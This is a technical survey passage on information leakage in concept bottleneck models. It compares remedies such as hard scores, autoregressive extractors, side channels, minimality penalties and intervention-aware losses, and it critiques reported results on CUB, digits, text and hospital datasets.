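Keeping leaked information out of a model can lower its label accuracy, and how much depends largely on what the concept list leaves out. A model that predicts the label only from the true concept values can do no better than choose the most likely label for each combination of values. Its accuracy is therefore at most

Σ P(c) max P(y | c),

where the sum runs over all combinations c of concept values and the maximum is over labels y. For the two annotated concepts in the majority example, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

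With per-species bird annotations and 200 equally common species, the formula gives a ceiling equal to the number of distinct concept lists divided by 200. With all 112 concepts, every species has its own list, so the ceiling is 100%. If a smaller set of concepts left 30 pairs of species with identical lists, there would be 170 distinct lists and the ceiling would be 85%.

Strict faithfulness doesn't reduce label accuracy when the concepts determine the label and the extractor predicts them well. Otherwise, the model loses accuracy because of missing concepts, mispredicted concepts or both. Some models, such as MixCEM, accept leakage and limit its harm instead of preventing it.

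### Hard scores and independent training

Hard concept scores and independent training both keep the label predictor from learning to use extra information in the decimals of soft scores, though hard scores can still leak information through their errors.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared these options with leakier ones on the same data and concepts. They used three datasets:

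- Handwritten digits, with six measurements such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large.
- CUB, with only 45 of the usual 112 concepts.
- Records of intensive-care patients, with 18 concepts for the severity of organ failure. The label is whether the patient recovered or died.

All the bottleneck models in the table use the same kind of label predictor, a small neural network whose decisions can be approximated by logical rules. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

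| Model | Digits: label | Digits: concepts | Birds: label | Birds: concepts | Patients: label | Patients: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.3 | 89.9 | 56.1 | 94.8 | 82.7 | 98.7 |
| Independent, soft | 45.1 | 89.9 | 53.7 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 98.7 |
| Sequential | 52.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 98.7 |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1 | 90.6 | 64.1 | 95.0 | 82.9 | 97.8 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 94.8 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
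| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 72.3 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| No bottleneck | 100.0 | – | 84.4 | – | 92.7 | – |

On digits, the hard model is 52 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate joint model. The gap is 16 points on birds and 1 on patient records. Six coarse measurements aren't enough to identify a digit, so the joint model gains a lot of accuracy on this task by leaking. On the patient records, even the joint model is 9 points less accurate than a network with no bottleneck, so any leakage recovered little of the missing information.

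Missing concepts may account for only part of the 16 points on birds. At 94.8% concept accuracy, the extractor gets more than two of the 45 concepts wrong per photograph on average. The hard model's label predictor was trained on true concept values, so it saw no such errors in training.

### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give two reasons why hard models predict labels less accurately than soft ones. The concept list may be incomplete, or the extractor may be too simple because it predicts each concept separately. For example, suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.5. Drawing the two values separately gives the animal both fur and scales a quarter of the time, and neither another quarter of the time.

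The autoregressive extractor predicts the concepts in a fixed order, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones. After drawing "fur", for example, it can give "scales" a probability near zero. To classify an input, the model draws 200 complete lists of yes-or-no concept values, applies the label predictor to each list and averages the results, which preserves the extractor's uncertainty. The label predictor trains on true concept values, so nothing in training rewards the extractor for encoding label information in its probabilities.

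Correcting one concept can also change the model's predictions for the others. The model sets the concept to the corrected value in every list and gives more weight to the lists in which the extractor assigned that value a high probability. If a person confirms fur, lists with scales lose weight, even if "scales" comes before "fur" in the order.

The tests used CUB with all 112 concepts and hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital label is an early warning score from 0 to 15, computed from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In both datasets the concepts fully determine the label, so a hard model could reach 100% label accuracy, and only its concept extractor's errors can lower that. In the table, a model's concepts count as correct only if all of them are right at once, a much stricter standard than the usual concept accuracy.

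| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
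| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The hospital results are the fairer comparison because all the models share the same label predictor design. The ordinary hard model is 1.4 points less accurate than the best joint models, but a hard model with the autoregressive extractor is more accurate than both. However, each pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds with the autoregressive extractor, compared with 27 for the ordinary hard model.

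The bird results are harder to interpret. The independent soft model's extractor never sees a label, yet the model gets all its concepts right no more often than the joint model with λ at 0.1. This is hard to square with Havasi and colleagues' view that leakage causes the soft models' poor concept accuracy. The hard model's extractor also trains on concepts alone and does 20 points better than the independent soft one, more likely because it trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60 than because of leakage. The hard models' label predictor also had a hidden layer, while the soft models' was linear.

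The autoregressive model gets all 112 concepts right on 81.4% of photographs, as one would expect if it recognized the species and filled in that species' list of concepts. A model that was right about each concept 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all 112 right on only about 3% of photographs. The autoregressive model's label accuracy is almost the same as its rate of getting every concept right, at 81.7%. Feeding earlier concepts into later ones makes such filling in easier. The design therefore prevents soft scores from leaking to the label predictor, but the extractor can still infer one concept from another, such as a bird's tail from its wings.

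As Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts, the hard models, including the autoregressive one, became more accurate, while the sequential and joint soft models became less accurate.

### A side channel for what the concepts leave out

When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for CUB. The extractor predicts these units from the input, and the label predictor uses them along with the named concepts. A second small network learns to predict the unnamed units from the named concepts alone. A user can keep the extractor's units for a more accurate label prediction, or replace them with the second network's predictions so that the label depends only on the named concepts.

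The same setup gives an estimate of how complete a concept set is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

C is 1 if the concepts contain all the information the input has about the label, and 0 if they contain none of it. In the majority example, the two annotated concepts supply 0.5 bits out of 1, so C is 0.5. A model that uses them is still right 75% of the time, because C measures the share of information, not accuracy.

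When the researchers withheld some of the concepts, the model with a side channel was about as accurate as a leaky joint model. With the channel turned off, it was as accurate as a hard model without one. The side channel therefore supplies the missing information separately, without raising the accuracy that the named concepts can reach on their own, so the explanation covers only part of the prediction.

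The channel can also repeat what the concepts contain. A hundred units can hold enough information to identify the species, so a label predictor could rely on the channel alone, and correcting the concepts would then have no effect. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked, although on CUB they were less effective when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), however, describe side channels as improving accuracy while introducing leakage of their own.

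### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) treats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar data. Its example is the experiment in which scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" helped predict whether other digits were odd or even. In the paper's version, the extractor was trained only on 4s and 5s, so its scores have no defined meaning for a 3, but they still vary with the digit's shape. More annotations of 4s and 5s would not help, and Marconato and colleagues argue that they could make the leak worse, because scores that track those two digits more closely also correlate more closely with the other digits.

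A GlanceNet has an extra network that reconstructs the input from the model's internal scores. Some of those scores are named concepts, which also predict the label, and the rest serve only for reconstruction. Training places the scores for each class around a typical point, or prototype. The model does not classify an input if its scores are too far from every prototype or if the reconstruction is poor. In Marconato and colleagues' illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its scores are too far from the prototypes, and an 8 because it is poorly reconstructed.

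The GlanceNets paper reports that GlanceNets are as accurate as leading concept models and have more interpretable concepts. However, they leave some inputs unclassified. That may be a good tradeoff when a person should handle unfamiliar cases anyway.

Rejection doesn't prevent leakage on familiar inputs. In the majority example, c₃ varies in the same way during training and use, so nothing would trigger a rejection. GlanceNets are also designed for "alignment", which means that a concept's true value determines its score. Full alignment would rule out encoding c₃ in the score for c₁. But the training penalty pulls the scores toward a prototype for the class, not toward a value set by each concept, so it doesn't discourage scores from carrying information about the class.

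*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that GlanceNets avoid leakage but objects that they align scores with the factors that generate the data, which may not match a person's own concepts. The method also falls short when the true concepts are entangled.

### Limiting what each score can hold

A heavier concept loss doesn't solve leakage because, as Almudévar and colleagues argue, that loss doesn't limit what other information a concept score contains. In statistics, a summary of data is sufficient for a quantity if it keeps all the information the data contain about that quantity, and minimal if it keeps nothing more. Ordinary training pushes each score to be sufficient for its concept, but nothing in it makes the score minimal.

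They add the missing requirement, I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0, which means that once the concept's true value is known, the score reveals nothing more about the input. To approximate it, they make two changes to training:

- Each yes-or-no concept gets a fixed target, +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. A penalty grows with the square of the distance between the extractor's output and the target.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is part of every score, so the label predictor can't detect very small differences.

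The noise makes the penalty effective. Let D be half the squared distance between the scores and their targets, summed over concepts and averaged over inputs. With noise of this size, the scores can carry at most D nats of information about the input beyond the true concepts. They can therefore lower the label loss by at most D below H(y | c), the lowest loss achievable from the true concepts alone. The penalty adds γD to the training loss, where γ is its weight. When γ is above 1, leakage therefore adds more to the training loss than it can remove, however the extractor encodes the extra information.

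Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, deliberately leaving some information out of the concepts. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of artificial pictures, the label is an object's shape. The concepts omit the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the colors of the floor and wall in Shapes3D. Together, the concepts and the omitted factors determine the shape. They kept 64 of 143 machine-made concepts for CIFAR-10, twelve random groups of attributes for CUB, and 20 of 85 attributes for a set of animal photographs.

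The table shows label accuracy and, in parentheses, the share of the uncertainty about the omitted factors that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. For the artificial pictures, γ was 1 for the weak penalty and 5 for the strong one. The corresponding values were 0.1 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 0.05 and 0.3 for birds and animals.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Hard, autoregressive |
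|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% (28.1%) | 92.7% (10.7%) | 24.9% (0.0%) | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% (18.1%) | 100.0% (2.5%) | 30.1% (0.0%) | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% (18.5%) | 72.4% (18.0%) | 70.5% (17.6%) | 68.9% |
| CUB | 77.6% (3.8%) | 78.3% (3.4%) | 73.5% (2.4%) | 75.5% |
| Animals | 91.1% (1.4%) | 90.6% (1.0%) | 88.7% (0.7%) | 89.9% |

The ceiling is visible in the results on artificial pictures, where every model predicted the concepts perfectly, so concept errors can't explain the losses. Two different remedies, a strong penalty and hard scores, reach label accuracies within one percentage point of each other, at about 24% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. The ordinary model's other 70 to 75 points came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a fall in accuracy isn't a defect, since it means the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts.

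With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the scores contain almost no information about the omitted colors, yet the model always predicts the label correctly. This can happen because the extractor can leak the shape itself, which reveals little about the floor or the wall. The measure tracks only the omitted factors, so a low value doesn't prove that a model has stopped leaking the label. Accuracy far above the ceiling is a better sign that it is still leaking.

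The penalty removed much less unwanted information on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the 18.5% fell only to 17.6%, while label accuracy dropped by three points. The researchers suggest that unwanted information is hard to remove completely when images vary a great deal, and that doing so may require a more capable extractor. They also used far smaller values of γ on photographs, all below 1, so leaking may still have been worthwhile. The calculation isn't a precise guide, since a γ of 3 on MPI3D still left an accuracy of 46.0%, well above the ceiling.

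Concept accuracy changed little. On CUB it fell from 96.3% to 95.8% under the strong penalty. The method also makes corrections simpler, because a concept that is present has a known score of +3, so nobody has to choose a percentile. When the researchers corrected only some of the concepts, models with a weak or medium penalty gained more than the hard models on CIFAR-10 and CUB. On the animal photographs, where leakage was already low, corrections worked about equally well in every model.

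Almudévar and colleagues criticize hard models because rounding keeps the extra information from reaching the label predictor but leaves it in the extractor's internal scores. Rounding may be enough for a person who wants to know why the model chose a label, but not for someone who reads the unrounded scores as descriptions of the image.

### Confining leakage to a few branches

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage only where the concepts are not enough to predict the label, rather than removing it everywhere. They train a decision tree to predict the label from true concept values. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a group of examples. For each group, they try to grow a smaller tree that can also use the soft scores of the concepts on that path. They keep the extension if it separates the labels further.

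In the majority example, the first tree splits the inputs into four groups by c₁ and c₂. The two groups where these concepts agree each have a single label and need no further split. In the other two, splitting on the decimals of the score for c₁ would reveal c₃ and remove a full bit of uncertainty about the label. The leak would affect half of the inputs, and the tree would show which half.

On a version of the digit task with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, the researchers extended three of fifteen paths. The largest gain came from the score for "large length", which removed 0.230 bits of uncertainty and raised accuracy in that group from 44.9% to 57.7%. When the scores came from a jointly trained extractor, the extension removed 0.968 bits and accuracy in the same group reached 80.7%.

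Label accuracy depends mostly on how much leakage the scores contain. On CUB with 45 concepts, the hard tree was right 46.5% of the time and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%. On the full digit task, extending the tree with jointly trained scores raised label accuracy from 47.2% to 83.2%, but concept accuracy was 83.4% instead of 89.9%. The extended tree gains accuracy by deliberately allowing leakage, and it records where the leakage happens.

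The record can still mislead. In one group, the concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the extension split them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. Although the rule appears to be about the breast, differences in this probability can come from anything else in the photographs. The researchers let the user stop at the first tree, but here that would mean accepting that the model can't tell the two species apart.

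Trees have the clear advantage that their rules are the model, so an explanation always matches the prediction. The logical rules extracted from the sequential network on the 45-concept bird data matched the network's predictions only 47% of the time. A network can therefore be more accurate than a tree and still be a poor source of explanations, regardless of what its concepts mean.

### Penalizing measured leakage

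If a measure of leakage is smooth enough, training can reduce it directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) does this with the concept–task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues. Its model, f-CBM, works on text alone or on images with text. During training, f-CBM estimates how much information each concept's predicted score and annotated score carry about the label. It divides the difference between the two estimates by the label's entropy, squares the result, and adds this as a loss. The weight on this loss starts at zero and grows, so that the extractor can learn the concepts first.

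They also replace the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), in which each concept contributes to each label through a learned curve instead of a straight line. This is meant to remove the incentive to leak that arises when the label predictor is too simple for the task. The curves add flexibility because their concepts are continuous similarity scores. With yes-or-no concepts, which take only two values, a curve can do no more than a line, so this design still couldn't compute a label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present.

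The next table compares f-CBM with an independently trained model that has a linear label predictor. AG News and DBpedia contain only text. N24News pairs news photographs with article summaries. Concept error is the typical distance between predicted and annotated scores, and the CLIP column gives the size of the underlying network.

| Dataset | CLIP | Label accuracy, no bottleneck | Label accuracy, independent | Label accuracy, f-CBM | Concept error, independent | Concept error, f-CBM | CTL, independent | CTL, f-CBM |
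|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | base | 90.6% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | large | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| N24News | large | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| CUB, 15 species | base | 91.3% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 0.121 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| CUB, 15 species | large | 95.8% | 72.3% | 85.3% | 0.081 | 0.273 | 0.025 | 0.045 |

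On text, f-CBM seems to avoid the trade-off. It matches the unrestricted network's accuracy on AG News and has a lower CTL than the independent model. Moreau and colleagues also compared it with CT-CBM, a text model that uses a side channel during training and removes it afterward. On AG News, CT-CBM had 91.0% accuracy and a CTL of 0.244. f-CBM had 98% less measured leakage, and its accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

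An experiment on N24News separated the effects of the two additions. The leakage loss lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Replacing the linear predictor with the KAN roughly halved the concept error and lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. Early in training, for example, scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although nothing in the concept's name justified the difference. By the end, the three sets of scores were almost the same.

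There was probably little accuracy to lose by keeping concepts faithful on these tasks. N24News has 195 concepts with continuous values, and the researchers kept only four easily distinguished topics: sports, music, food and technology. Even the independent model came within 0.6 points of the unrestricted network. With a concept set this rich, a model can be highly accurate without leaking.

The low average CTL is also weak evidence, because an average of 0.004 over 195 concepts adds up to 0.78 times the entropy of the label. A large leak could therefore be spread across many scores, though much of that total may be the same information counted repeatedly. The correction test is better evidence. On N24News, f-CBM's accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more of its concepts, while CT-CBM's accuracy fell.

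The bird results are less favorable. With the larger network, f-CBM's label accuracy was 13 points higher than the independent model's, but its CTL was almost twice as high and its concept error more than three times as high. This contradicts the researchers' statement that their model has much lower leakage than its competitors on every dataset. The task is also unusual because the researchers gave the model a text description of each bird, written from its annotated attributes, so the input already contained many of the concepts.

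We can't tell from the published CUB results which remedy reduces label accuracy least. Havasi and colleagues used 112 concepts and 200 species, Ragkousis and Parbhoo used 45 concepts, Almudévar and colleagues used twelve random groups of attributes, and Moreau and colleagues used 15 species with text. Their underlying networks and measures of leakage also differ, so remedies can be compared directly only within each study.

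Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, also use curves, which they derive from boosted decision trees, and keep only a few concepts for each label. They argue that a linear predictor encourages leakage between concepts because, when the true relation is curved, it compensates for the poor fit by combining correlated concepts, some of them irrelevant. The concept scores come straight from a frozen vision-language model, so the method changes which scores affect the label but not what the scores contain. The same is true of limiting the number of effective concepts.

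### Adding and refining concepts

Adding a concept is the only remedy that can raise the ceiling on label accuracy. A new concept splits inputs that had the same concept values into smaller groups, and choosing the best label for each group is at least as accurate as choosing one label for all of them. In the majority example, annotating c₃ raises the ceiling from 75% to 100%. The concepts then determine the label, so the model has no missing information to leak, and strict faithfulness doesn't lower accuracy if the extractor can predict all three concepts. On CUB, Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that measured leakage shrank as they added groups of concepts.

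The new concept has to be visible in the input. Havasi and colleagues found that as concepts were added on CUB, completeness reached 1 while label accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. They suggest that the last concepts added describe features, such as belly color, that the photograph sometimes hides. A person who knows the bird could supply these concepts as corrections, but the extractor can't reliably predict them when they are hidden.

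Leakage can show where to look for new concepts. In the small digit task, "large length" had the most informative soft score, so dividing length into finer categories would be a natural first attempt. The model also needs a concept that separates the two woodpeckers that share a group, such as how much of the head is red.

Annotating concepts is expensive. CUB's 312 attributes for 11,788 photographs required almost 3.7 million answers, and each further attribute would require 11,788 more. Annotating each species once would take only 200 answers per attribute, but would again reward a model for recognizing the species instead of the attribute. Specialists have to annotate x-rays and biopsies. Vision-language models are much cheaper annotators, but Debole and colleagues found that the quality of their answers varies widely.

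*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds its concept set without annotation. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's internal representation into a large pool of recurring patterns, few of which are active at once. In each round, it finds the inputs on which the bottleneck model differs most from an unrestricted classifier, the teacher. It then looks at the parts of those inputs that only the teacher uses and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. It stops when the accuracy gap is small enough or more patterns no longer help. The paper reports accuracy close to the teacher's with fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods.

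The patterns have no names until the selection is finished. Software can then propose names and test them, for example by editing an image to see whether a pattern responds to color or to shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the few dozen names, partly because a well-named pattern can influence the label for the wrong reason. The usual measures of leakage don't apply because these concepts have no annotated values, which are needed to calculate the ceiling and to subtract the information faithful scores would contain.

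## Whether leaked information can be harmless

A short concept list limits label accuracy, so some designs deliberately pass extra information to the label predictor. Defenders of these designs argue that this does no harm if the concept scores stay accurate and correcting them still improves the label.

### Concept embedding models

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced models that mix a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. With 16 numbers per vector, 112 bird concepts give the label predictor 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

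Correcting a concept selects one of its two vectors. To prepare the model for these corrections, a training procedure called RandInt randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. In those cases, the label loss updates only the vector that matches the true value, because the other has a weight of zero.

The vectors raised label accuracy most when the concepts were incomplete or when no linear rule could compute the label from them. On one artificial task, they raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points over models with single scores. On celebrity faces, with 256 classes and only six concepts, the model was about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

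Each vector contains much more than the concept it is named after. In the vectors for "has white wings", photographs of white-winged birds formed one cluster, and within it photographs of similar birds lay close together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret this as a meaningful hierarchy, but it is also leakage, because a vector for white wings shouldn't reveal the species. Saralajew and colleagues likewise found that these vectors hold species information missing from the displayed scores.

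Another of the 2022 experiments can be interpreted in the same two ways. The researchers trained a model on 28 of the bird concepts, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from the model's vectors. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that the vectors are interpretable, but because the concept labels were assigned per species, any vectors that identify the species would also predict the missing concepts well.

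### Models with a side channel

Hybrid or residual models add units that aren't tied to any concept alongside the concept scores. Correcting a concept preserves the information in these units, but the label predictor may rely on them and ignore the concepts. This happened in the 2022 experiments, where a hybrid model was highly accurate but correcting its concepts changed its accuracy little. RandInt did not help this model the way it helped the concept embedding model.

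Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs with one formula,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where z is whatever the side channel carries and the sum runs over all values of c and z. Replacing p(z | x) with its average over the training data, p(z), switches the side channel off, because z then no longer depends on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same after this change. At a score of 60%, four predictions in ten change when the side channel is off.

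They found that leading models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on information outside the concepts. Penalizing the difference between predictions with and without the side channel reduced this reliance and made corrections more effective. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) address the same problem with three methods for separating the information in the free units from the information in the concepts.

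A model can also need a side channel when its concept set is complete. For example, if the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present, a model with a linear label predictor has to send the answer through the side channel. Debot and Marra point out that a simple, readable label predictor can therefore make a model depend more on unreadable information.

### When leakage counts as benign

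*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept sets are usually incomplete in practice because nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. A model with an incomplete set is less accurate without leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few users would accept that loss.

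The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. They assume that each concept's representation Ĉᵢ has two parts: an aligned part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With R for all the residual parts together and −i for "all concepts except i", the conditions are

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

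Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the aligned part of a concept is as informative about the label as the true concept, so that correcting the concept changes what it should.

In the majority example, the input provides 0.5 bits of information about the label beyond c₁ and c₂. A free unit that carries c₃ supplies these 0.5 bits, so sufficiency holds. Sufficiency fails for the code that stores c₃ in the decimals of the score for c₁, because a correction overwrites the whole score and leaves no residual.

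A design can fail the localisation condition even when its scores are faithful and its free unit is completely separate from them. Once c₂ is known, the true value of c₁ supplies 0.31 bits about the label. Once the free unit has also revealed c₃, c₁ supplies 0.5 bits, because it determines the label whenever c₂ and c₃ disagree. The two sides of the condition therefore differ by 0.19 bits. This can happen whenever the missing information changes how much a concept matters to the label.

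To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss to training, the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[−log P(y | g(x) with all concepts set to c)].

The free units keep the values the extractor computed. The minimum of this loss is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change the first term, so it can lower this minimum only by making the residual more informative about Y given C. In the majority example, a free unit that carries c₃ lowers the minimum from 0.347 nats to zero. In an ordinary bottleneck model, which has no residual, giving L_int a very large weight amounts to independent training.

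This argument covers sufficiency but not localisation. The paper suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution. If training keeps placing a concept's true value in one unit, using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, the paper describes an ordinary network trained with L_int but without a concept loss. During training, 22 of its internal units were overwritten with the true values of 22 bird concepts. Supplying true values for these units afterward improved the predicted label, and the units' own outputs had learned to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

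A hybrid model can meet both of the position paper's conditions and still predict labels without using its concepts, so the label predictor also needs suitable training for corrections to be useful. The paper doesn't claim that the two conditions alone guarantee useful corrections.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The paper's hybrid model, which had 22 bird concepts and 500 free units and was trained with L_int, reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model. The two models had almost the same concept AUC, at 0.937 and 0.939. Without L_int, correcting the hybrid's concepts did not improve its accuracy, but with L_int, accuracy rose steeply as more concepts were corrected.

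The paper also tests whether the hybrid uses concepts in the same way as the independent model, by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models' linear label predictors. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The paper questions whether anyone who considers the independent model interpretable has reason to deny that the hybrid is.

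One reason is that the comparison covers only the top five of the hybrid's 522 weights for each species, and the other 517 can together outweigh them. The free units also have no fixed range, so one with large values can strongly affect the prediction despite a small weight. The two models' accuracies differ by almost 26 percentage points, so they must predict different species for at least a quarter of the photographs.

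Missing concepts also explain less of the accuracy gap than they seem to. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used a similar incomplete bird task, again with 22 concepts in seven groups, and a set of animal photographs with 9 of its 85 concepts. They also trained a linear classifier on the true concept values to measure how well those concepts alone predict the label.

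| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard scores, no side channel | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Their model, with 20 free units | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On birds, a classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts identifies the species 84.9% of the time, more often than any of the leaky models, including the position paper's hybrid. A faithful model could in principle match that figure. The strict model falls short mainly because it cannot predict the concepts well enough from photographs, so the leaked information probably makes up for mispredicted concepts more than for missing ones. The animal task fits the position paper's argument better, because the leaky models there are about 16 points more accurate than the classifier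 given the true concepts.

L_int works best in designs where a correction leaves the leaked information in place. When the position paper applied L_int to an ordinary joint model on the animal task with nine concepts, the model was more accurate than an independent one before any corrections, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote its concept scores. With all 112 bird concepts, corrections helped every leaky model in the paper even without L_int, though they helped some much less than they helped the independent model.

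### A correction that moves the error

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed that sufficiency and localisation do not ensure that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average label loss after the concepts in S have been set to their true values, and R_∅ is the average loss before any correction. A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse on average.

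Their Theorem 1 states that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses one annotated concept C and one missing factor U, each true half the time. The label is the number Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The extractor gets C wrong with probability p, and its prediction is Ĉ. The free unit does not store U directly. Instead, it records whether Ĉ and U differ:

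Z = Ĉ ⊕ U,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept score, so it outputs Ĉ + b(Ĉ ⊕ Z). As long as nobody changes the score, it always recovers U correctly, even when the score is wrong. When a person corrects the score, Z stays as it was and the comparison gives the wrong value for U.

The table shows the four cases in which the extractor is wrong, with b = 3.

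| C | U | Ĉ | Z | True label | Prediction before correction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The correction fixes the concept but increases the label error from 1 to 3, and the squared error from 1 to 9. In general, the average squared loss rises from p to b²p, so the harm grows without limit as b increases.

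Two features of the example limit what the theorem establishes. First, sufficiency holds only approximately. The free unit falls short by the entropy of the extractor's errors, which is 0.47 bits out of 1 when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. The approximation is therefore close only when the extractor is rarely wrong, and harmful corrections are then rare too. Second, the harm can grow without limit only because the label's range does. If the labels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average squared loss rises by p(b − 1)/(b + 1), which is always less than p. The share of exactly correct labels doesn't change, because the prediction is wrong before and after the correction in all four rows.

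The example still exposes a weakness in the two conditions. Suppose the free unit stored U, and the label predictor computed Ĉ + bZ. Every correction would then produce the right label. This harmless design meets sufficiency exactly but falls short of localisation, because a score that is sometimes wrong is less informative than the true concept. The harmful design falls short of sufficiency by the same amount, so a user cannot tell from the size of the shortfall which design is safe. L_int would favor the harmless design, because its loss after full correction is zero.

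### Correcting one concept at a time

L_int covers only the state in which every concept is correct, but a person using a model with hundreds of concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore corrected concepts one by one and measured harm at every step, first on simulated data with five annotated concepts and all 120 possible orders of correction. When the model had no special training, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. L_int removed the harm after full correction but not at the steps before it.

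Their remedy is a second loss, L_mono, which penalizes any single correction that increases the label loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))].

Here ℓ(S) is the label loss on one example after the concepts in S have been corrected, and i is the next concept to correct. Both S and i are sampled at random during training. The penalty can change the free units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so training cannot reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts.

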